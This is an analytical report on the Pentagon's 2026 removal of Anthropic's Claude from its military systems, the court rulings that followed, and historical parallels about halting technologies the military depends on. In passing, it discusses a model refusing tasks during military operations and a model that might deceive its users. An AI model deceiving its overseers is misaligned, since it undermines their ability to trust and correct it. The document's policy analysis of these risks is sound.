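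The military got access to Claude, the only frontier model on the Pentagon's secret networks, through both Anthropic's own contract and Palantir. Anthropic's contract had only about $2 million in recorded obligations in August 2025, so Claude may have barely appeared under Anthropic's name in the spending data.

The Intercept says the agreement that Anthropic refused to sign in early 2026 would have allowed its technology onto classified networks. But Claude was already running on those networks, so Anthropic was more likely rejecting the terms for keeping it there.

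In the Maven Smart System, Claude ran inside Palantir's software alongside the image recognition that Maven began with. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* notes that recognizing objects in drone footage can help people identify, verify and choose strike targets. A language model can also let them question and summarize the material, but public sources don't say exactly which of these steps Claude performed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters in September that all Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. He said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. As a senior Pentagon official, he had good reason to call the switch a success, but his remarks confirm that Maven had relied on Claude.

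### Claude in wartime

The evidence that Claude was used in combat is weaker than the evidence that it ran on military networks. The most specific report concerns the bombing campaign in Iran. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in the campaign, including for "target identification". George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) says more cautiously that systems helping to identify targets "reportedly" used Claude.

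Hegseth and the president had given the military six months to phase the model out, so commanders who kept using it at the start of the war were not disobeying, although The Intercept describes their use as happening despite Hegseth's ban. The strikes began on February 28, a day after the president's order, and Central Command apparently preferred to keep using a supplier that the government had just called a security risk. The reports don't settle whether it could not change tools in the middle of an operation or saw no need to hurry while the rules allowed it to wait.

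Far too little is public to estimate how much a sudden shutdown would have disrupted operations. The answer depends on whether Claude chose among possible targets or only summarized reports about them, how many targets it affected, and whether analysts could have done the same work in time. The disruption to a fast campaign could be large if analysts would have needed an extra day on each target, but close to nothing if Claude only tidied their notes.

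Even Anthropic may not know how the military uses its models. Bloomberg News asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and he said he did not know. His answer seems to conflict with the account that Anthropic engineers could monitor queries, though they could see individual requests without knowing how the answers were used. It also weakens the hope that a developer close to the military would be the first to notice a danger in its model.

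News reports have also linked Claude to the American operation in Venezuela, but it is unclear what the model did or whether its absence would have mattered.

### Eight companies on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) described the deals as formal agreements "for lawful operational use". But a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still working out the details.

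Officials left out most of the information needed to judge the deals' importance. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) notes that they gave no contract values or timing and did not say which models would run first. SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear which products the deals cover. Nvidia, for example, is best known for its chips but also publishes language models. Oracle (2026) advertised interoperability and choice across its technology, which suggests that its role is to host other companies' models more than to compete with them.

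According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools were already in use for military scenarios before May, and the new agreements also allow staff to use them in everyday operations. SpaceX had become a supplier of language models by merging with xAI earlier in the year.

Everyday use of the models may matter more for a halt than having more suppliers, because staff stop using older methods when they use a model for routine work, not only in exercises or crises. The agreements permit everyday use, but nothing announced in May shows how common it has become.

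Some researchers think the change is already deep. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an Institute for National Strategic Studies paper published by the Pentagon's university, argues that AI is becoming part of how the military acquires and filters knowledge and acts on it. One of its examples is Hegseth's plan to put Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. The paper describes this integration as still planned, so the example is better evidence of where the military is heading than of how it works now.

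### GenAI.mil: many users, shallow use

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that officials also promised Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, and ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026.

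All three models are approved for unclassified work, up to Impact Level 5, but Hegseth's strategy called for the platform to give staff leading models "at all classification levels". The Pentagon says the military version of ChatGPT will support document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms.

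By May, 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, about 43 percent of those the Pentagon built it for. That figure predates ChatGPT and Grok on the platform, and it includes people who tried it only once. It also includes some who were required to use it. One official told Vincent that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, which is sensible.

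Another official described how shallow the use still was. GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model, and the official could not build agents on it or use it inside an email inbox. The official estimated that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. But in July a GenAI.mil team was already training sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, so either the feature was reaching units unevenly or the official had not heard of it.

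GenAI.mil is easier to shut down because it has no API. A person has to type or paste in each request, and no other military system depends on the answer. If it were shut down, people would lose a convenience, but no logistics program or radar display would fail. Once other software can call the model automatically, a shutdown could break systems whose users don't know they rely on AI.

The number of users is a poor measure of how much the Pentagon depends on AI models. In an invented example, if a million people each lost ten minutes a week without the models, the Pentagon would lose about 167,000 hours of work. If 500 analysts each lost 20 hours a week, it would lose 10,000. The first loss is much larger, but most of those people could finish their memos a little later, while the analysts might be preparing that night's targets.

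GenAI.mil is unlikely to stay as limited as it was in September. Creating agents for office work across the department is one of the seven priority projects in Hegseth's strategy, and the Pentagon says it will add features to ChatGPT over time. The official who complained wants the tools to do more, and thinks the department has the vision but "a lot of work to do to get there". If deployment had been halted in 2026, most of the platform's users would still have been able to do their jobs the old way. A few years later, the same order could affect a workforce that had connected the models to its inboxes, forms and other software.

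## Removing Anthropic from military systems: a test of how hard it is to switch

The analysts who used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks relied on AI more than most users of GenAI.mil did. President Trump ordered the government to drop the company on February 27, the day before the war with Iran began, and a little over seven months later the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. This episode is the best available measure of how much losing a supplier disrupts the Pentagon, but it is imperfect because Claude kept running for nearly all of that time.

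### Two limits, and a demand to drop them

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute, drawing on emails and court declarations from both sides. By January 2026, the policy governing the military's use of Claude was looser than the public usage policy. It allowed work such as analyzing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

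In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and Pentagon officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Emil Michael that Claude's training and testing did not show it to be safe for either use. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

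The Pentagon's main objection was to a supplier setting the terms. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the Pentagon held that once the military buys a tool, it follows its own standards and procedures to decide whether and how to use it. Officials denied wanting either of the disputed uses. The radio station WFMD reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

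Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander who needed a supplier's permission during an operation would have a fair complaint, whatever one thinks of the limits. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

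If Parnell described the Pentagon's intentions correctly, the Pentagon was ready to lose the model its classified users relied on most in a dispute over two uses it did not want. Its leaders evidently cared more about controlling the terms than about keeping the supplier.

### The threat to compel supply

On February 24, Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude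 without the two limits.

Lin considered the threats inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The second threat is also relevant to a halt, because it suggests that the government might try to force a developer to keep supplying a model it had withdrawn after finding a serious flaw. Hegseth never invoked the law, so no court has had to decide whether the law would let him rewrite a supplier's terms.

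Amodei refused in public on February 26, and the next afternoon the president posted his order on social media, telling Anthropic to be helpful during the six-month phase-out or face "the Full Power of the Presidency", including civil and criminal consequences. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that the company would keep providing its services for up to six months. In the D.C. appeals court, Anthropic pointed out that the government was contradicting itself by banning contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The demand for continued supply is good evidence that the government depended on Claude, because officials who could do without it would have had no reason to insist on it.

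According to evidence that the government did not rebut, a Claude model running on a Pentagon system does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type into it. This evidence is stronger than thezvi's report that Anthropic engineers could monitor queries. Anthropic could therefore refuse to supply its next model, but only the government or its contractors could withdraw one already in service.

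### The orders and their limits

On March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of the defense code lets him exclude suppliers from national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies to executive agencies more generally. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

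Hegseth had gone further in his February 27 post, which barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. They also told the California court that the Section 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude in work for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law-firm summary of the case. A contractor could even use Claude under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately prohibited it.

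The most important exception was the phase-out period, which let the units that relied most on Claude keep using it. Officials may also have expected a settlement. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### How long it took

Civilian agencies acted on the president's order within days, but the Pentagon took far longer. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring, blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

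| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | 0 | The president orders agencies to stop using Anthropic |
| March 6 | 7 | The Treasury has removed Claude by about this date |
| March 17 | 18 | The Pentagon's AI chief says replacing Claude in Iran operations will take over a month to begin |
| March 20 | 21 | A Marine Corps officer says the Corps will not use Claude in Maven |
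| June 8 | 101 | The Pentagon is reported to be testing replacements |
| August 27 | 181 | The six months end |
| September 10 | 195 | Michael says about 90 percent has moved |
| October 5 | 220 | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The Pentagon finished removing Anthropic from its systems 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave the March estimate for Iran operations. Colonel Arlon Smith made the Marine Corps statement three weeks after the order, in an interview with Rozouvan and Barton for *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part* (2026). That timing may only mean that the Corps had not yet built much around the model.

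In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). This fits a pattern in which models take longer to replace the more deeply they are used.

Faster approval of new suppliers made the deadline more realistic. Anthropic's vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months. Newer AI companies say that getting onto classified networks used to take that long too, but that the military now does it in under three months. At the old pace, a company starting from nothing on the day of the order would have been ready in late August 2027, a year after the deadline.

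But the main replacements had agreements for classified use from the start. Axios reported that xAI had recently signed one when the ban came, and OpenAI's contract for classified networks is dated the same day as the president's order. The switch still took more than seven months. If the companies' figure is right, approval can account for at most three of those months, so most of the delay probably came from other work.

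### What slowed the switch

Switching was hard partly because Claude was connected to so many systems. Staff had to remove it from each one piece by piece, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could be used on a classified network, according to Scientific American. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the magazine that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Users also had to learn what mistakes a new model makes.

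Testing also caused delay. Before the Pentagon accepted each new Claude model, its staff and cloud providers gave the model prompts that imitated real military work and compared the answers with those of earlier models and of people. A replacement presumably had to go through similar tests, which would mean the Pentagon was repeating for its new suppliers work it had already done for Anthropic.

Contractors faced a separate problem, because many had built Claude into their own products. Several trade associations told the California court that members had lost contracts, seen "workflows thrown into disarray" and been forced to redesign what they sold to the government. The associations were asking the court to strike down the orders, so they had reason to stress the damage, and they gave no total for it. Nobody has published what the switch cost the Pentagon either.

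Some users and officials were reluctant to leave Anthropic. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, draws on interviews with former defense officials and contractors. One former senior official said there had been "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" and other tools. Axios's sources had warned in February that Grok was unlikely to be a like-for-like replacement. This does not prove that the new models were worse, since people often dislike changing tools and the models improved over the seven months.

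### Whether the removal was complete

Michael told Vincent and other reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he meant 90 percent of users, systems or tasks. If the easiest systems went first, the remaining tenth could have been the hardest to replace.

Michael also had a stake in the dispute. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and wrote the four-page memo that the designation was based on. Lin found no support in the record for Michael's central claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. So his estimate needs support from people with less at stake.

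Several people familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account, saying that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the week before October 5 for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Sources also described Claude's use through Maven, which Michael said had moved to other models months earlier. Both accounts could be true if the sources were describing earlier use of Claude in Maven, or if a few offices were slow to switch, but the accounts may simply conflict. The BBC's evidence is also limited because several sources were anonymous and some were former officials or contractors.

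The Pentagon did not announce that it had stopped using Anthropic's AI until the BBC asked about continuing use. A spokesperson then confirmed the halt to MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). No outside body has verified it, but the timing is plausible. If the work had moved at a steady pace since February, the tenth remaining on September 10 would have taken about three more weeks. Kahn, who had no part in the negotiations, told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play".

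### Mythos and the return of civilian agencies

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were seeking access to Anthropic's newest model. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, the company announced that it would offer Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials at several agencies and gave some government partners access. Ten days later Amodei met White House officials and discussed "opportunities for collaboration".

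Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the Pentagon's own National Security Agency had begun deploying it. One BBC source said Pentagon employees used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, "throughout the whole period of the controversy". In practice, Mythos seems to have been an exception to the ban.

Officials apparently wanted Mythos's capabilities enough to deal with a company they had just called a security risk. This differs from the usual kind of lock-in, because Mythos was too new for anyone to have built years of habits around it or let older skills lapse. Dropping an older model with close rivals was easier than giving up a capability that rivals might not match.

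Civilian agencies also returned to Anthropic once the court blocked the wider ban. On October 27 the company agreed to give federal, state and local governments a 40 percent discount on usage, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). Anthropic says weekly users of its government product have grown about eightfold since February, a figure no one has independently verified.

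The Department of Health and Human Services, which had said in March that it was disabling Claude, later planned a short contract for Claude without open competition, arguing that no other product could continue its existing deployment. In FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, read the department's notice as an admission of dependence. She thought the reasoning questionable because the services described were fairly general, and she suspected that officials wanted to avoid the trouble of switching. But the department could switch when it had to. Earlier in the year, it had begun moving a Food and Drug Administration chatbot from Claude to Google's Gemini.

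### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on March 9, and the two courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the orders for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
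| Final ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction in force | Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

Neither early ruling stopped the migration. Lin's March injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. The appeals judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". MeriTalk reported that, as a result, contractors couldn't use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

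In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond first. She also held that Section 3252 covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had not shown that he considered milder measures, as the law requires.

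By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could reach into models already in use, and relied instead on a loss of "trust". It conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose its own AI supplier, so her decision did not restore Anthropic's military work.

A month later Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority accepted that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. The majority also held that any failure to follow the required steps before the designation was harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic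 From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive. It ruled that the 2018 law does not require one because the law covers manipulation by any person, a reading that relies heavily on the word "manipulate". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on that point, arguing that the 2018 law required the same malicious intent as Section 3252, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

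Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported. On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

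In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take Anthropic's case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic won, Claude would return to the Pentagon's networks only if officials chose to buy it again.

The designation also had gaps in practice. In mid-October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needed to apply the ban broadly. According to Mondaq, contractors did not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer told them to in writing.

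### The risk of a supplier that can refuse

The appeals court accepted that a model trained to decline certain tasks can endanger a military operation even if its developer means no harm and cannot access it after deployment. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations.

The evidence for it was thin. One example was an agency where Claude had refused researchers' questions. The California court identified this as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and found no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. The other was a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. In Michael's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a contractor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that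 the company had no objection.

Still, the worry makes sense in principle, because a commander can't be certain how a model will respond to an untested request, and a refusal at the wrong moment could matter. The same is true of rivals' models, so to be consistent, the Pentagon would have to press every supplier to reduce refusals, as it has already pressed OpenAI.

Refusals and usage limits are among the few ways a developer can stop a dangerous military use on its own, and under the ruling the government may exclude a company partly because it has kept them. Other developers have seen how much this could cost. Anthropic told the court that, by its own estimate, the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers contacted it with doubts about dealing with the company. The public reaction partly offset the damage. *US Federal Government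 And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026), a brief for Congress, describes a surge in public use of Claude alongside greater caution among contractors.

The ruling also strengthens the government's power to stop using a model. Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks. If a later administration believed that a model was deceiving its users, it could cite the same law to remove the model from military systems without proving that the developer had bad intentions. The law covers what the government buys and what its contractors use on government work, so it would not help anyone stop a training run.

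### What this says about halting AI

The removal suggests that the Pentagon is not locked in to one company. During a war, it gave up the frontier model most deeply embedded in its classified work, although some users worried about the alternatives. It accepted months of disruption to win a dispute over contract terms, so it would probably accept similar disruption if one company's model turned out to be dangerous. The next removal should be easier because more suppliers are in place.

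Conditions in 2026 favored the Pentagon, though, because Claude kept running while staff installed its replacements. S, the military capability lost, therefore probably stayed small despite the slow switch. An order to switch Claude off at once would have been much harder to accept. Stanley's March estimate implies that commanders in the Iran campaign would then have waited more than a month for a replacement to begin arriving.

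The evidence on how hard it would be to halt every developer's models is even weaker. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he believed other vendors would do the work, and a general halt would remove that option. Public accounts of the migration describe analysts moving to ChatGPT or Grok, not returning to work without a language model. The Pentagon's ability to change suppliers therefore shows little about whether it could manage without any of them. By May it had cleared eight companies for its classified networks, so it may have had more AI after the dispute than before.

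In March Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", yet its model stayed on military systems for months. Lin concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage. Kahn's account suggests another reason for the delay, that officials could not remove the model much faster. If she is right, a model with a dangerous flaw could stay in targeting software for months after the government decided to remove it, unless commanders were willing to switch it off before a replacement was ready.

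## Earlier cases in which the military relied on a company or weapon facing a halt

Claude kept running until its replacements were ready, so Anthropic's removal never forced the Pentagon to choose between a stop order and a capability it needed. Some older disputes came closer to forcing that choice. Since 1949 the US government has twice faced the breakup of its main telephone company. It has also faced the loss of a satellite network, a court-ordered shutdown of its mobile email and a president's threat to cancel contracts with its main rocket company.

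Those disputes show how officials responded when someone tried to stop something they used, and whether the rest of the government went along with them, though none involved a danger on the scale that worries people who want to halt AI.

### Bell survives, 1949 to 1956

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System provided most local and long-distance telephone service in the United States, made the equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric and did research at Bell Laboratories. On January 14, 1949, the Justice Department sued AT&T, accusing it of monopolizing telephone equipment, and asked the court to make it give up Western Electric. Telephone service would have continued, but the Pentagon cared about the combination of laboratory, factory and network, which did defense work as one organization.

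In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the government's antitrust suit against AT&T suspended until the war ended. AT&T's lawyers argued that the case was taking key executives away from defense projects. Lovett wrote to the attorney general in March to ask for a postponement. The attorney general refused, but the case barely moved anyway. House investigators later found that nobody in Lovett's department had independently checked whether a trial would hold up the war effort. Judge Harold Greene recounted these events in his August 1982 opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, drawing on a 1959 House investigation.

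The Eisenhower administration was more receptive. In June 1953 the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, told AT&T's general counsel that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case", according to a memo the lawyer wrote the following March. That summer the Pentagon asked AT&T to explain why the Pentagon should want the suit to end, and AT&T wrote its answer to look like the Pentagon's own work. A week later Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Brownell AT&T's text with two minor changes. The letter said that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

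By early December 1955 the two sides had reached an agreement, and in January 1956 a court approved it as a consent decree, a settlement that takes effect as a court order. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications and license its patents to anyone who applied, with no royalties on existing patents. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications.

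The effect of the Pentagon's letter is unclear. History of Computer Communications, an online history, offers another explanation. Eisenhower's antitrust chief, Stanley Barnes, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to resolve as many as possible quickly. At private meetings in April and July 1953, Justice Department staff suggested that they might drop the demand that AT&T give up Western Electric. The April meeting came before Wilson's letter, so the letter may have given Brownell a respectable reason to do what he already wanted to do.

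The government's change of position between 1952 and 1953 is more informative than the settlement itself. In 1952, in the middle of a war, the Pentagon needed Bell's engineers at least as much as it did a year later. Lovett made a smaller request, for only a delay, and the attorney general refused. By the summer of 1953 the war was ending, and a different attorney general was ready to give up the government's main demand. The change of administration explains this shift better than any change in how much the military relied on Bell.

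### Bell breaks up, 1974 to 1984

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, and the trial began in January 1981. In *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (1983), Bolling, an Army colonel who had managed military communications, estimated that about 85 percent of the Pentagon's strategic telecommunications ran over AT&T facilities. AT&T also designed new circuits for the Pentagon and repaired broken ones, even when other companies had supplied part of the line.

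On February 21, 1981, within weeks of taking office, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the attorney general not to accept any breakup of AT&T that would disrupt the parts of its network the Pentagon needed to control its nuclear forces. He then told the Senate that he wanted the antitrust suit dismissed, and in April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, repeated this in writing.

The attorney general and his deputy had stepped aside because of past ties to AT&T. That left the case with William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, who told reporters he intended "to litigate it to the eyeballs".

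In a formal study in June, Pentagon officials predicted that a breakup would have a serious short-term effect and a "lethal long-term effect" on the country's ability to rely on the network. They claimed that no contract could make up for the loss of a single company planning and running the whole system. The study also went to the president, and the suit continued.

AT&T then offered the Pentagon's study as evidence in its defense. The judge, Greene (1981), found in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* that the Pentagon had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts, which nobody at the agency that wrote the study seemed able to check. AT&T was the only private company allowed to comment on the draft, and officials had consulted no company that favored a breakup. Greene also found that some of the officials had not acted "within the bounds of propriety". He admitted the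 study because the Pentagon had held the same view for decades, but he gave it less weight than he would have given independent work.

On January 8, 1982, AT&T and the Justice Department announced a settlement in which AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies. In return, it kept Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and its long-distance business, and was released from the 1956 limits that had kept it out of computing. The settlement separated local from long-distance service, which the Pentagon's study had warned against. AT&T had supplied much of the Pentagon's technical case, and once the company settled, defense officials were left to make that case alone. If a frontier developer agreed to a pause, the Pentagon would likewise have to make the technical case against it without the company's help.

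The Pentagon did get some concessions. The new local companies had to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and AT&T had to give them priority support until September 1987. Greene said the Pentagon had legitimate worries about whether the contact point would have enough resources, who would pay for it and what authority it would have. The Justice Department addressed the Pentagon's objections in about a third of a page of its 142-page response to public comments.

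AT&T's 22 local telephone companies became seven regional ones on January 1, 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry* (1984). Military communications did not collapse, and the foreword to Bolling's book suggested that competition might improve them. But the Pentagon had almost two years to prepare, and the telephone lines stayed on. Because the stop was so gentle, the breakup is limited evidence that a government will overrule its military.

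In his 1982 opinion, Greene also described the letter that AT&T had drafted for Wilson. He wrote that the history of cooperation between AT&T and the two departments gave him little confidence that they had acted only in the public interest. Bolling concluded that Weinberger's predecessors had neutralized his efforts. Officials who exaggerate their reliance on a company can lose credibility the next time they object.

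### Iridium: a small contract that kept a network in orbit

Iridium's 66 satellites, plus spares, let people make calls from a handheld phone anywhere on Earth. The network cost about $5 billion and went bankrupt in August 1999, within a year of starting service. Motorola, which operated the satellites, planned to burn them up in the atmosphere unless someone made a suitable offer. According to the Clinton Library, the Pentagon wanted the network to survive because it was the only low-orbit system that covered the whole planet, which made it useful as a backup in emergencies.

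On December 6, 2000, the Pentagon signed a two-year, $72 million contract with a new company that was buying Iridium out of bankruptcy. The contract gave 20,000 government users unlimited calls, at about $150 per user per month. Options could extend it to December 2007 and raise its value to $252 million, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The Clinton Library gives the purchase price of the network as $25 million, while FlightGlobal reported $6.5 million.

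FlightGlobal also reported that, with the Pentagon paying, the company needed only 40,000 more subscribers to break even. The $72 million was less than 2 percent of what the network had cost, but it made the business viable, which is a good reason not to dismiss the AI contracts for being small.

The Pentagon wanted to keep Iridium's satellites aloft partly because it needed to relieve an overcrowded military satellite system, and the agency that signed the contract said the government had no other secure handheld service of this kind, as IT World Canada reported. Good Morning America's *Pentagon Moves to Keep Iridium Satellites Aloft* (2000) reported that the Pentagon also wanted to avoid "widespread anxiety" about satellites coming down.

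Iridium had failed commercially, and no court or regulator had ordered it to stop. The Pentagon's rescue therefore didn't require anyone to defy the law or accept a known danger. It shows only that officials will spend money to keep a capability they can't get elsewhere.

Burning up the satellites would also have been permanent, because nobody was likely to spend another $5 billion to replace them. A halt to AI deployment is easier to reverse, because a developer can switch a model off and keep a copy. Officials who doubt the case for a halt could therefore still agree to a temporary one.

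The Pentagon's reliance on Iridium grew after the rescue. SpaceDaily's *US Defense Department Renews Contract With Iridium* (2003) reported that the Pentagon exercised its first option to extend the contract, and Defense Industry Daily later described further contracts that the government awarded to Iridium without competition.

### BlackBerry: an exemption for the government

In 2005 James Spencer, a federal judge in Virginia, was considering whether to shut down most BlackBerry service in the United States. Research In Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, had lost a patent suit to NTP, a Virginia company that held patents on wireless email. NTP wanted an injunction barring Research In Motion from selling or running the service.

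The government had as many as 200,000 BlackBerry users, according to Fox News' *U.S. Jumps Into BlackBerry Patent Battle*. In November the Justice Department told the court it was "imperative" that federal workers be able to keep using their devices. It asked for a 90-day delay so that agencies could list who would be affected, the legal news service Out-Law reported. In February 2006 it gave the court a list of 138 agencies to exempt, including the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, according to JURIST's *DOJ asks judge to exempt government from possible BlackBerry shutdown*.

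*NTP Waters Down Injunction To Shut Down BlackBerry* (Meland, 2006) reported that NTP backed the government exemption because it hoped this would help it win the injunction. NTP gave up little, since federal law already lets the government use a patented invention without permission if it pays compensation. Exempting the government from a halt can remove the halt's most powerful opponent.

It was less clear that the exemption would work. Deeth Williams Wall's *BlackBerry® — An Essential Government Service*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that Research In Motion had no simple way to tell which users worked for the federal government. UPI's *Networking* (2005) reported that the Justice Department argued an injunction would prevent the company from providing the services that government users needed. The exemption was never tested, because Research In Motion settled with NTP for $612.5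 million in 2006 and the service never stopped.

A military exemption from an AI halt would be easier to apply than one for BlackBerry, because models on classified networks already run separately from the public versions. A developer could switch off the public versions and leave the classified ones running. Funding the exempted models would be harder. A developer that could sell only to the Pentagon would lose nearly all its revenue, and the government might have to support it as it had supported Iridium. The exemption could also defeat the purpose of the halt. Military use did not make BlackBerry email more dangerous, but a flawed AI model could do the most harm inside a targeting system.

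### SpaceX: a threat the government didn't carry out

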